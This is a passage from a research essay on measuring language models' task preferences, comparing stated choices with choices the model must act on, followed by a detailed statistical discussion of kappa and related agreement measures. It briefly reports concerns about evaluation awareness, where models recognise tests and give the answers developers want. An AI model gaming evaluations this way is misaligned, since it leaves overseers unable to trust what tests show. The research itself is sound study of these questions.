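The prompt was also ambiguous, and a model could reasonably have taken it for a survey. It told the model that it would be assigned one of the tasks and asked for its preference "before we assign it", but didn't promise to follow that preference. It then said that some tasks came with reference files, which the model would get at the time of completion, and told it to begin work immediately.

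Position bias was especially large in this experiment. Other things being equal, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first task by odds of 257 to 1. Models that never reason before answering had an average bias of 417 Elo points, compared with 101 for the others. The direction of the bias could also change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option when choosing between two questions, but towards the first when choosing between two occupational tasks.

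Wang and colleagues randomised the order and included a position term in their Bradley-Terry model, so their scores account for position bias. But each model chose only once between each pair of questions or occupational tasks. If a model is heavily biased, that one choice is very weak evidence of which option it prefers, even when scores based on hundreds of choices are sound.

As in *Utility Engineering*, the more capable models chose more coherently, and position bias may again explain part of this. On questions, leaving out the most biased models weakened the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles only slightly, from −0.67 to −0.60. On occupational tasks, the correlation without those models was just −0.25 (p = 0.42).

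None of the three experiments included a version where the models chose between the same options without having to do the work, so we can't tell whether having to do it changed any of their answers.

### Is the design incentive-compatible?

Wang and colleagues describe their design as incentive-compatible. One objection is that the model still names its choice, a letter on the first line, before it has done anything. Language models write from left to right, so that letter depends only on the prompt and any reasoning before it. Wang and colleagues reply that the choice fixes what the model must then do, and that the model knows this.

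They reply that people also order dinner before they eat it, and that these orders still reflect what people like because they anticipate the meal. The instruction to perform the task could affect a model's choice in the same way.

The design rewards truthful choices only if the model has something to lose, which is harder to arrange. Converting 160 temperatures would take up a person's afternoon, but a model has no other use for the time, does not get tired as far as anyone knows, and starts the next conversation afresh. Wang and colleagues use the number of output tokens as a proxy for effort, but concede that exertion may work differently in models.

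Announcing a consequence is also separate from delivering it. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same instruction to choose a task and complete it, adds the chance to opt out, and runs every pair in both orders. It measures the choice by the probabilities the model assigns to A and B as its first token. A researcher could calculate those probabilities before the model starts the task, and they would be the same whether or not it then did the work. In a fresh conversation, then, the choice can depend on the model's expectation of the work but not on the work itself.

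Some evidence connects these choices to what a model goes on to do. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. The probe gave a direction in that activity associated with preferred tasks. Pushing the activity along this direction while the model processed a task's description had a large effect on which task it completed. This makes it less likely that the letter on the first line is an empty label. But the same internal signal might also affect stated choices, and it need not reflect what a model would give up for a task.

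So the models in these experiments do act on their choices, but nobody has yet shown that they have an incentive to choose truthfully.

### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reports a similar test with 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Of these, 3,170 were based on records of real use. The rest included harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its choice. Anthropic showed models two tasks at a time and told them to complete the one they preferred. It computed Elo scores over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar records.

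Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had preferences that correlated most strongly with difficulty. It was also the only model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency. By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences* notes that Anthropic found a weak preference for easier tasks in Claude Opus 4, although that test used different tasks.

Anthropic does not report whether the models finished the tasks they chose, or whether anyone checked the work. It is doubtful that they would complete harmful tasks. One of the lowest-rated requests was for help sabotaging a customer's car. If Mythos Preview chose that task, it would probably just give a short refusal, so the task's low score doesn't show how the model would respond to having to do the work.

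Anthropic also varied the prompt. One version, a casual paraphrase, did not require the model to complete its choice, which makes it close to a stated choice. In another, the tasks came from a shared queue and other agents would complete whatever was left. Two more asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. Scores from these versions and the standard prompt had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89.

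Dropping the requirement to do the work therefore left the ranking mostly unchanged. The comparison is rough because the paraphrase also changed the wording. Harmful tasks probably come near the bottom whatever the prompt, which raises the correlation. A correlation between scores also doesn't measure how often the two prompts led to the same choice for a given pair. Asking which task was most helpful changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.48.

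The shared queue helps distinguish a preference for a kind of work from a preference about who gets help, which is a problem for the other designs. Suppose a model chooses to help a worried pet owner instead of someone with a broken program. It may favour that kind of work, or it may favour the pet owner getting help. If another agent will take the remaining task, both people get help either way, and the model's choice only decides which agent does which task.

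Anthropic has continued to assess its models in this way. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, lists task preferences among the card's topics. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, the wider welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5 followed procedures similar to those of earlier assessments.

### Ending a conversation

Letting a model end a conversation is an easy way to make its choice consequential, because the model cannot reopen it. Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a command line, web access and a tool for ending the session. Each model had 20 sessions of up to ten turns. The stronger models more often used all ten turns, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often got confused by the tools and quit early. Ending a session therefore does not always mean that a model prefers to stop. A more controlled test could offer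 a choice between ending the session and converting another hundred Roman numerals, and then vary the number of numerals.

Anthropic used stated choices to ask models about ending interactions. It asked whether they would prefer a welfare measure or giving a user minor help, such as saving the user several hours of work. When the measure was the ability to end interactions, five models chose it 23% of the time on average.

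Answers to such questions depended heavily on the framing. Across all the welfare measures, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the measure over minor help 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when it came from Anthropic's welfare team, and 90% with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

### A checklist for a real consequence

Before treating a model's choice as a consequential commitment, a researcher should check five things:

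1. The prompt tells the model what will follow from each answer.
2. The model has reason to believe it.
3. The researcher delivers the consequence in full.
4. The consequence differs between the two options.
5. The model's choices respond when the consequence becomes larger or smaller.

The main threat to the second condition is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises the test has little reason to believe that picking 3 will get it deleted. Wang and colleagues argue that their results are less vulnerable because the model has to do the work whether or not it recognises the test, and because most of the choices have no obvious right answer.

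The first argument is persuasive for short tasks, since the model will do the work itself and doesn't need to trust anyone else to deliver it. The second is weaker for some of their findings, because it isn't hard to guess which answer a developer would approve of when one of the questions is obscene or harmful. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi makes a related complaint about Anthropic's welfare assessments, that Claude Opus 5 seems better at giving the right answers to test questions.

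Delivering the promised work may affect whether models believe such promises in the longer term. A broken promise can't affect a choice the model has already made, but developers may train later models on papers that describe the deception. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, Mythos Preview has already told Anthropic's welfare team that its assessments could not be trusted. Delivering the work also lets the researcher see whether the model does the task it named, and whether it does the whole task.

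Judged by the checklist, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Reason to believe | Delivered | Response to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and pleasure game (Keeling and colleagues) | Weak | No | In some models |
| Shutdown, deletion and free time (Mikaelson and colleagues) | Weak | No | In some models |
| Lists (Wang and colleagues) | Strong | Yes, but no reported check that lists were complete | Five pairs of lengths |
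| Questions (Wang and colleagues) | Strong | Yes | Not tested |
| Occupational tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Moderate | First 300 tokens only | Not tested |
| Mythos Preview tasks (Anthropic) | Strong for harmless tasks | Completion not reported | Not tested |

All six designs tell the model what will happen, although the occupational prompt is unclear about whether the model's preference decides the assignment. The options in each design also have different consequences, except perhaps when both tasks are harmful and the model would refuse either.

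The response to size is easy to test when the options are tasks. A researcher could have a model choose between solving ten crossword clues and sorting a list of 10, 20, 40 and then 80 words. If the model chooses sorting less often as the list grows, the amount of work matters to its choice. But a model might also favour the shorter list when it is only asked which it would prefer. To find out whether expecting to do the work makes a difference, the researcher has to offer the same pairs under both conditions, one where the model must do the task it chooses and one where it only states a preference.

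## How to pair the two methods and compute their agreement

Pairing the two methods means offering a model the same pairs of tasks twice, once as a question and once as real work. Small differences between the two prompts can produce a gap between the two sets of choices that has nothing to do with consequences, or hide one that does. The percentage of matching choices, the most obvious measure of agreement, can also be high even when the two methods have little in common.

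### A matched design

A matched experiment has two arms, one for each method. Both use the same items in the same words, and the prompts differ only in what they state will follow the choice. The stated version might read "Choose one of these two tasks. Write A or B on the first line, then stop. Nobody will carry out either task." The consequential version would replace everything after "first line," with "then complete the task you chose." Both prompts use the verb "choose" because Jee and Shaw's film questions showed that a change of verb can change the ranking. If one prompt used "prefer" instead, the verb alone might explain a gap between the arms.

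The model version, temperature, reply format and reasoning setting should also be the same in both arms. A model may still reason for longer when it expects to do the work. There is no need to prevent this as long as both arms allow the same amount of reasoning, since it could be one way a consequence affects a choice.

Each arm should also run at least twice on every item, with a new conversation for every prompt. If a researcher runs each arm only once and gets two different answers, they can't tell whether the methods disagree or whether the model would have changed its answer even under the same method. For 200 items, two runs per arm require 800 conversations, and in 400 of them the model has to do the work.

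The researcher should randomize the order of the two options separately for each run in each arm. Suppose a model has no preference between the tasks and always picks the first option. If both arms list every pair in the same order, the model picks the same task both times on all 200 items, and agreement is perfect. If the researcher draws the order separately for each arm, the two orders match on about half the items, so the choices do too.

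Milder position bias causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose the order decides a model's answer on 40% of items, the median in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. On the other 60%, the model has a firm preference that is the same in both arms. With a shared order, the arms agree on every item. With separate orders, they agree on 80%, because the position-driven answers match only half the time. The 100% figure doesn't show that position decided 40% of the answers. The 80% figure understates how well the preferences match, but researchers can detect and correct this with repeated runs.

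When the options are ordered separately in each arm, the same task may be "A" in one arm and "B" in the other, so the researcher has to convert each letter back to its task before comparing the arms.

Finally, the researcher should write down a rule for handling refusals before seeing any results. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studied moral dilemmas, let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing one of two actions. It left those answers out when ranking the models' preferences and reported how often they occurred. The same rule would work here. An item would count towards agreement only if the model made a choice in both arms, and the researcher would report the number of refusals in each arm next to the result.

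The rule for counting refusals can change the result a good deal. Suppose a model chooses in both arms on 200 items, matching on 172, and refuses to commit on another 20. Agreement is 86% if the refusals are left out and 78% if they count as mismatches. In the consequential arm, unlike in a survey, the model can also write "A" and then decline the task or do the other one. It seems reasonable to count this as a refusal, since the model has not committed to anything. But if it happens often, it is worth reporting separately, because the written letter may well match the model's stated choice.

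### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

No published study seems to report both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa for stated choices and consequential commitments on the same items, so the counts below are invented. Each of 200 items pairs a milder task with a harsher one, such as converting 20 temperatures and converting 200. The model chose once per item under each method.

| | Committed to milder | Committed to harsher | Total |
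|---|---|---|---|
| Stated milder | 164 | 16 | 180 |
| Stated harsher | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The two methods gave the same choice on 164 + 8 = 172 items, so raw agreement is 172/200 = 0.86.

To see how much of this could be chance, imagine that the two arms have nothing to do with each other but keep their overall rates. The stated arm picks the milder task on a random 90% of items, and the consequential arm on a random 88%. Both would pick the milder task on 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2% of items and the harsher task on 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2%. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.804. Cohen's kappa compares the excess over chance with the largest excess possible:

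κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.29

Chance alone would produce about 161 matching items. The experiment produced 172, which is 11 above chance out of a possible 39. Kappa is 1 when the methods always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

If the model had split its choices evenly between milder and harsher tasks, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 172 matches would give a kappa of (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. Kappa is lower in the lopsided case because the model's general preference for milder tasks is enough to predict most of its answers. Only the exceptions, where the model chooses the harsher task, can show whether the methods detect anything more specific than that preference. The stated arm produced 20 exceptions and the consequential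 arm 24. They had 8 exceptions in common, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

Kappa therefore doesn't count the methods' shared finding that the model usually prefers mild tasks. For some purposes, that finding is the main result. A company deciding which jobs to give an agent might care far more about the 90% and 88% than about whether the methods find the same exceptions. Papers should report the two choice rates along with kappa, since readers can't recover them from kappa alone.

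Many papers on AI evaluation don't correct agreement for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveys 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. Of these, 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters, and another five reported only raw agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

### A published case of 95.1% agreement

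Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) found high raw agreement with low kappa in a marketing study, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*. They compared two providers rather than two ways of measuring a preference, but the statistics work the same way. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models to recommend products, then recorded where each brand that neither recommended had dropped out: it never came up, it came up in the model's web searches but not in the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it.

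The two providers' models lost the brand at the same stage in 7,380 of 7,763 cases, or 95.1%. But the brand had never come up in 96.8% of the OpenAI cases and 96.1% of the Anthropic cases, so the expected agreement by chance was 93.0%. Kappa was 0.29, the same as in the invented example, although raw agreement was nine percentage points higher.

Jack and colleagues report all of this openly, but they put more weight on the steady rise in raw agreement, from 81.2% for the best-known brands to 99.6% for the most obscure. They argue that it would have stayed flat if lopsided totals alone explained the overall figure. This does not follow, because each group of brands has its own totals and its own chance agreement. Both providers failed to find the most obscure brands in 99.6% of cases, so chance agreement in that group must be at least 0.996 × 0.996, or 99.2%. Raw agreement would rise in much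 the same way if the two providers had nothing in common except that both rarely find obscure brands.

They also report a figure that makes the agreement look weaker than it is. In the 450 cases where at least one provider's models had come across the brand, the two providers' models agreed on its stage 14.9% of the time. That figure excludes the 7,313 cases where neither had, which make up nearly all of the agreement. Two unrelated classifications with the same totals would agree on about 1% of the cases left after that exclusion, so 14.9% is well above chance. A researcher who excludes the most common type of match needs to recalculate the agreement expected by chance.

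Raw agreement and kappa can rank two results differently. In their comparisons between other pairs of models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed 96.3% of the time with a kappa of 0.55, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agreed less often (95.7%) but had a higher kappa (0.61).

### Categories must mean the same thing on every item

The calculation above sorted every choice into "milder" or "harsher". A researcher might instead number the two tasks in each pair at random, as option 1 and option 2, and calculate kappa from the numbers. This looks like a harmless change of bookkeeping, since no answer changes. The milder task is now option 1 on about half the items, and the expected table becomes:

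| | Committed to option 1 | Committed to option 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated option 1 | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Stated option 2 | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Raw agreement is still 0.86, but each arm now appears to split its choices evenly, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.72. The random numbers hide the model's general preference for mild tasks, so kappa is calculated as if the model were equally likely to make either choice.

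Kappa is informative when each choice is coded by whether it is the milder option, because "milder" means the same thing on every item, unlike "option 1". If the options are numbered at random, chance agreement is always about 0.50, so kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. A paper could report that kappa as a correction for chance when it is only raw agreement on a different scale.

Some sets of items have no natural categories. If one item pairs a kayak with a car and the next pairs a poem with a spreadsheet, no label like "milder" applies to both pairs. The researcher can instead choose a property that applies to every pair, such as which option is longer, harder or more creative, and calculate kappa for that. Different properties will generally give different kappas for the same answers, because each corrects for a different general tendency. It is best to choose the property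 before collecting the data, since it would be easy afterwards to pick the one that gives the most favorable result.

### How precise is kappa?

A simple formula for the standard error of kappa, which the statistics page *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* gives, is

SE = √[raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / n] / (1 − chance agreement)

where n is the number of items. In the example this is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200) / 0.196, or about 0.125. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.04 to 0.53. So 200 items are barely enough to show that the two methods agree more often than chance, and they leave open whether the agreement is slight or moderate.

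The interval is wide mostly because the choices are lopsided. If they had been evenly split, the same formula would give an interval from 0.62 to 0.82. With the lopsided choices, an interval that narrow would require about 1,300 items.

Very small samples are even worse. In *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI systems in use, a second rater checked seven of Ansari's ratings and matched five exactly. Kappa was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari warns against relying on either figure.

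The real uncertainty in a preference experiment is probably larger than the formula gives. The formula treats chance agreement as known exactly, although the researcher estimates it from the same data. It also assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 items come from a pool of 25 tasks, each task appears in 16 items on average, and one oddly worded task can affect every item it appears in. Jack and colleagues had a similar problem because each of their prompts covered many brands, so they redrew whole prompts at random 1,000 times and recalculated agreement each time. A preference study could do the same with tasks.

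Before they start, researchers can also adjust the options so that the model's choices split more evenly, as the teaching note *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* advises for reliability studies in general. For instance, they could shorten the harsher task, so that the model chooses between a long list of crossword clues and a short list of temperatures. A pilot run would show roughly the length at which its choices divide. However, the model answers less consistently when the options are closely matched, which adds noise.

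### The dispute over which coefficient to report

Statisticians have argued for decades about results like the one in the worked example. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare several measures on 14 hypothetical tables. In two of these tables, the raters agree on 85% of cases, but kappa is 0.70 when they split the cases about evenly between the two categories and 0.32 when they put most of them in one category. Like many critics before them, Shankar and Bangdiwala call this a paradox. They recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala invented.

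Two better-known alternatives are the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1. PABAK sets chance agreement to 0.50 whatever the choice rates are. In the example it is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, the same as the kappa for random option numbers, which also has chance agreement of 0.50. AC1 uses the kappa formula but sets chance agreement to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average rate of choosing one category. Here π is 0.89, so chance agreement is 0.196 and AC1 is (0.86 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.196) = 0.83.

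Gwet (2008) argues for AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. In his example, two raters agree that 118 of 125 cases are positive and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly below zero. Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement in such cases because it treats every rating as a potential guess. In his view, agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater is guessing, and a lopsided result suggests that the raters mostly knew the answer. He estimates the share of cases in which a rater guesses as 4π(1 − π) and assumes that guesses lead to agreement half the time, which gives the chance term of 2π(1 − π).

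*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applied both measures to psychiatric diagnoses and favoured AC1. For schizoid personality disorder, pairs of raters agreed at least 88% of the time. One pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, and the paper considers the AC1 value more consistent with such high agreement.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would disagree if both had choice rate π. AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement. As choices become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely, so the same raw agreement should count for less. Kappa falls accordingly, but AC1 rises. Vach and Gerke give an example in which two raters each say "yes" 90% of the time and agree on 80% of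 cases. AC1 is 0.76, even though this is the lowest agreement possible at those rates.

In the worked example below, the middle column gives the value of each measure for the invented data. The column to its right gives the values expected from two unrelated methods with the same choice rates. The last column shows the values when raw agreement is still 0.86 but the choices are split evenly.

| Measure | Example | Unrelated methods, same rates | Even split |
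|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0 | 0.72 |
| PABAK | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| B-statistic | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

An AC1 of 0.83 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two unrelated methods would score 0.76. Only kappa has a fixed value, zero, for unrelated methods, so it is easier to interpret when one wants to rule out that the methods are unrelated.

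AC1 may also be unsuited to this comparison because Gwet assumes that a rater who isn't guessing gives the correct answer, so two confident raters can never disagree. This may be reasonable for a diagnosis, where the patient either has the disorder or doesn't. But a model might firmly say that it prefers the clues and just as firmly choose to sort the words when it has to do the work. The experiment is meant to detect that kind of disagreement, which the derivation of AC1 rules out. The formula also treats an even split as a sign that every case involved a guess, although a model with firm preferences could easily choose the milder task on half the items.

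*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for each category instead of using a single coefficient. Agreement for a category is twice the number of items on which both methods chose it, divided by the sum of the times each method chose it. For milder tasks this gives 2 × 164 / (180 + 176) = 92%, and for harsher tasks 2 × 8 / (20 + 24) = 36%. Unrelated methods that chose each category as often as these did would get 89% and 11%. The separate figures show where the two methods disagree much more clearly than a kappa of 0.29 does.

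*Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, a study of hospital records, warns that PABAK can be misleadingly high and encourages researchers to report kappa, the overall rates, the agreement for each category and all four cells of the table. This seems the best policy for preference studies too, because the four counts take up little space and let readers calculate any of the disputed coefficients.

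Verbal labels are less useful. Many papers use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which calls a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Caban objects that the scale was designed for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority for AI, and Vach and Gerke object to using it for AC1. On this scale, the worked example would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

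### Correcting for noise

A kappa of 0.29 could mean that the two methods measure different things, or that both measure the same thing unreliably. Running each arm twice helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the researcher compares the two runs of each arm in the same kind of table and gets a kappa of 0.60 for the stated arm and 0.40 for the consequential arm. At the choice rates in the example, the two stated runs agree on about 93% of items and the two consequential runs agree on about 87%. Agreement of only 86% between the two arms is then much less surprising.

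The correction divides the kappa between the methods by the square root of the product of the two within-method kappas:

0.286 / √(0.60 × 0.40) = 0.286 / 0.490 = 0.58

The result estimates the correlation between the model's underlying choice probabilities in the two arms. For each item, let p be the probability that the model picks the milder task in the stated arm, and q the probability that it does so in the consequential arm. Both vary from item to item. Assume that the model picks the milder task at the same overall rate, m, in both arms, and code each answer as 1 for milder and 0 for harsher.

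1. Let C be the covariance of the two arms' answers across items, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Both arms pick the milder task with probability m² + C and the harsher task with probability (1 − m)² + C. With unrelated arms C would be zero, so raw agreement exceeds chance agreement by 2C.

2. The largest possible excess over chance is 1 − m² − (1 − m)², which simplifies to 2m(1 − m). Kappa is therefore C / [m(1 − m)].

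3. On any given item, random variation in one conversation has no connection with random variation in another. It adds nothing to C on average, so C equals the covariance of p and q.

4. The same reasoning applies to two runs of one method, except that both runs now have the same probabilities. The covariance of p with itself is its variance, so the kappa within the stated arm is Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]. Within the consequential arm it is Var(q) / [m(1 − m)].

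5. Dividing the kappa between the methods by the square root of the product of the within-method kappas cancels m(1 − m). This leaves Cov(p, q) / √[Var(p) × Var(q)], which is the definition of the correlation between p and q.

The denominator is also the highest kappa we could expect, even if the two methods measured exactly the same disposition. With within-method values of 0.60 and 0.40, it is 0.49, so the observed 0.29 should be compared with 0.49 rather than 1.

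The example doesn't quite meet the assumption of equal rates, since the arms chose the milder task 90% and 88% of the time. When the rates differ, the exact version of the correction replaces the kappa between the methods with phi, the ordinary correlation between the two columns of zeros and ones. Phi is 0.287 here, which changes the corrected value only from 0.58 to 0.59. With rates as far apart as 90% and 60%, the researcher should use phi.

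Repeat runs are independent only if the order of the options is redrawn for every repeat, as it is between the arms. For the model whose answers depend on position for 40% of items, two runs of one arm with separately drawn orders agree 80% of the time, as the two arms do. If the model picks the milder task about half the time overall, all three kappas are 0.60 and the corrected correlation is 1, which is right because the model's preferences are the same in both arms. If the repeats kept the original order, they would agree perfectly, so the within-method kappas would be 1 and the corrected correlation would stay at 0.60.

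In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, Thompson and Walter (1988) similarly warn that the errors in paired epidemiological measurements may not be independent. They also relate kappa to how much misclassification weakens a measured association.

The correction also magnifies the uncertainty. Dividing the ends of the rough interval for kappa, 0.04 and 0.53, by 0.49 gives a range from 0.08 to 1.08. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the data are compatible with almost anything from nearly unrelated methods to identical ones. Even this range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 0.60 and the 0.40. A corrected figure from 200 lopsided items is at most a reason to collect more data, and papers that report it should always report the uncorrected kappa too.

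The correction also does not remove a constant influence, such as a habit of naming the more creative-sounding task, because that influence is part of p. The implications of a low corrected correlation for validity are a separate question.

### Can one model count as two raters?

Cohen devised kappa for two raters who each classify the same cases. In Caban's survey, four of the 55 papers applied a measure of this kind to repeated runs of one model. He argues that this is a mistake because there is no second rater and the correction for chance is undefined.

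This does not apply to the kappa between the two methods. Caban's own rule is that Cohen's kappa is for exactly two fixed raters who sort every item into the same set of categories. The stated and consequential prompts meet it because each is a fixed procedure that classifies all 200 items as milder or harsher. Each also has its own choice rate, and the two can disagree for systematic reasons. Both prompts use the same model, so they may share its biases, just as two doctors who trained at the same hospital may share biases. Shared biases limit what we can conclude from agreement, but they don't make the coefficient meaningless.

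The objection does apply to the within-method kappas in the noise correction, which come from repeated runs of one prompt, but here it is partly about what to call the statistic. Kappa can still be computed from the two columns of answers that two runs produce. As the derivation shows, the result is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between items rather than from noise, which is a standard definition of reliability. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures, note that an estimate from a one-way analysis of variance, the usual way to divide up such variation, is algebraically equivalent to Scott's pi. Scott's pi differs from Cohen's kappa only in using one pooled choice rate, which makes sense for two runs of the same prompt.

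Caban is right that consistency within a rater differs from agreement between raters, and that papers should not present one as the other. He cites with approval a study by Wei and others that estimated how often a model judge changes its own verdict and removed that inconsistency from the estimate of the judge's agreement with people. The noise correction follows the same principle. A paper can avoid the confusion by calling the within-method figures "repeat reliability" and using "agreement" only for comparisons between the two methods.

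### When to compare rankings instead

Researchers often fit a utility model to each arm instead of comparing the arms item by item. This gives every task two scores, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores measures how similarly the methods order the tasks overall. That can differ considerably from how often the methods lead to the same choice.

Suppose there are twelve tasks, and the consequential arm ranks them exactly as the stated arm does, except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. The rank correlation is 0.96, and the two rankings imply the same choice on 60 of the 66 possible pairs, or 91%. But if the researcher tested only the six swapped pairs, perhaps because close choices seemed the most interesting, the rankings would imply opposite choices on all of them. Measured agreement therefore depends heavily on which pairs the experiment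 includes.

A ranking also doesn't show how strong the preferences are. A model might choose clues over sorting 95% of the time when asked, but only 55% of the time when it has to do the work. Clues rank above sorting in both arms, so this pair doesn't lower the rank correlation, but a single stated answer would match a single commitment only about 54% of the time. Item-by-item agreement reflects this weakening, but without repeats it can't be distinguished from other kinds of noise.

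Rank correlation suits questions about general tastes, such as whether a model that says it likes creative work also tends to choose it. It needs no shared category like "milder", so it works for mixed sets of options, and combining many choices into one score removes much of the noise. But with a dozen tasks, it compares only twelve pairs of scores, even if thousands of choices went into them. A researcher who wants to predict which of two particular tasks a model will choose, based on what it says about them, needs the agreement on individual items.

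## What studies of enacted choices and later behaviour found

No published study seems to report raw agreement and kappa for the two methods on the same items, although one could exist under another name. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study that compared stated with revealed preferences and found "only moderate internal coherence", but don't give a rate of agreement. Anthropic came close by comparing task scores with and without the requirement to do the work, but didn't compare individual choices.

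Several other studies measured a model's stated preferences and then recorded other behaviour, such as which room it entered, which cause it recommended or how well it wrote. Most of them never offered the model a second choice between the same options, so they can't show how often a stated choice matches a commitment. But they do show that stated preferences carry over into some kinds of behaviour much more than others.

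### Stated interests and the rooms a model enters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came closest to testing a real commitment. They asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about, using three wordings and repeating each 100 times. When asked what they would *most* like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly named consciousness and understanding. Sonnet 3.7's answers were less consistent. It mentioned AI 78 times under one wording, but creativity, language and AI about equally often under another (44, 40 and 39 times).

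Tagliabue and Dung then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics. The others held coding problems, repetitive requests, and criticism of the model. The rooms swapped contents from session to session. The model toured all four rooms, saw the opening words of every letter, and could then move freely between them. It had to answer each letter it opened, so choosing a letter meant taking on a small task.

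Each model had ten sessions of free exploration, ten with entry fees and ten with entry rewards. The fees and rewards began after the model had read four letters. In the fee sessions, it received 200 coins and was told that the favourites room now cost 20 coins to enter, the criticism room 2, and the other two 10 each. In the reward sessions, entering the favourites room earned 2 coins, the criticism room 20, and the other two 10 each.

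Tagliabue and Dung report "reliable correlations" between stated preferences and behaviour but print no correlation coefficients. Their tables do allow a simple count, however. Because the coins came in later, the first room a model entered was a free choice in all 30 of its sessions. The first column of figures below gives the number of sessions in which that was the favourites room, and the rest give the average share of letters that the model read there:

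| Model | Favourites room first (of 30) | Free exploration | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 23 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 26 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 16 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

A model that picked rooms at random would enter the favourites room first in seven or eight of 30 sessions and read 25% of its letters there. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were far above both figures when no coins were at stake.

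Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Sonnet 3.7 did not show the pattern, because it read letters from all four rooms about equally. But it went to the favourites room first about twice as often as expected by chance, so it may have had a weak preference for those topics. Its stated interests were also the least settled among the three models, so the two measures may be consistent, with both reflecting a weak preference.

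The first-room counts are a kind of raw agreement, 77% for Opus 4, but kappa would be useless here. The stated favourite is the same in every session, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.77, equal to the observed agreement, and kappa is zero. It would still be zero if the model had gone to its favourites first in 29 of 30 sessions. A meaningful kappa would require items on which the stated choice varies, such as pairs of letters drawn from all four rooms. Tagliabue and Dung never asked the models how they ranked coding, repetitive work and criticism, so there was only one stated preference to check.

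The results with coins are harder to interpret. Sonnet 4's share of favourite letters fell by about half under both fees and rewards. Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a 25% share is a sign of strong preference, because the favourites room cost ten times as much as the criticism room. For an ordinary good, a price difference that large should cut consumption to almost nothing.

That comparison assumes that coins matter to the model, but nobody told the models what the coins were for, and the coins could only buy entry to rooms. Opus 4 had at least 128 of its 200 coins left at the end of every fee session for which a balance was recorded. The models also paid to enter a room, not to read each letter, so one payment of 20 coins gave access to all 20 favourite letters. Sonnet 4 often misunderstood this and got stuck in loops during the fee sessions, so some of its decline may have come from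 confusion about how the environment worked.

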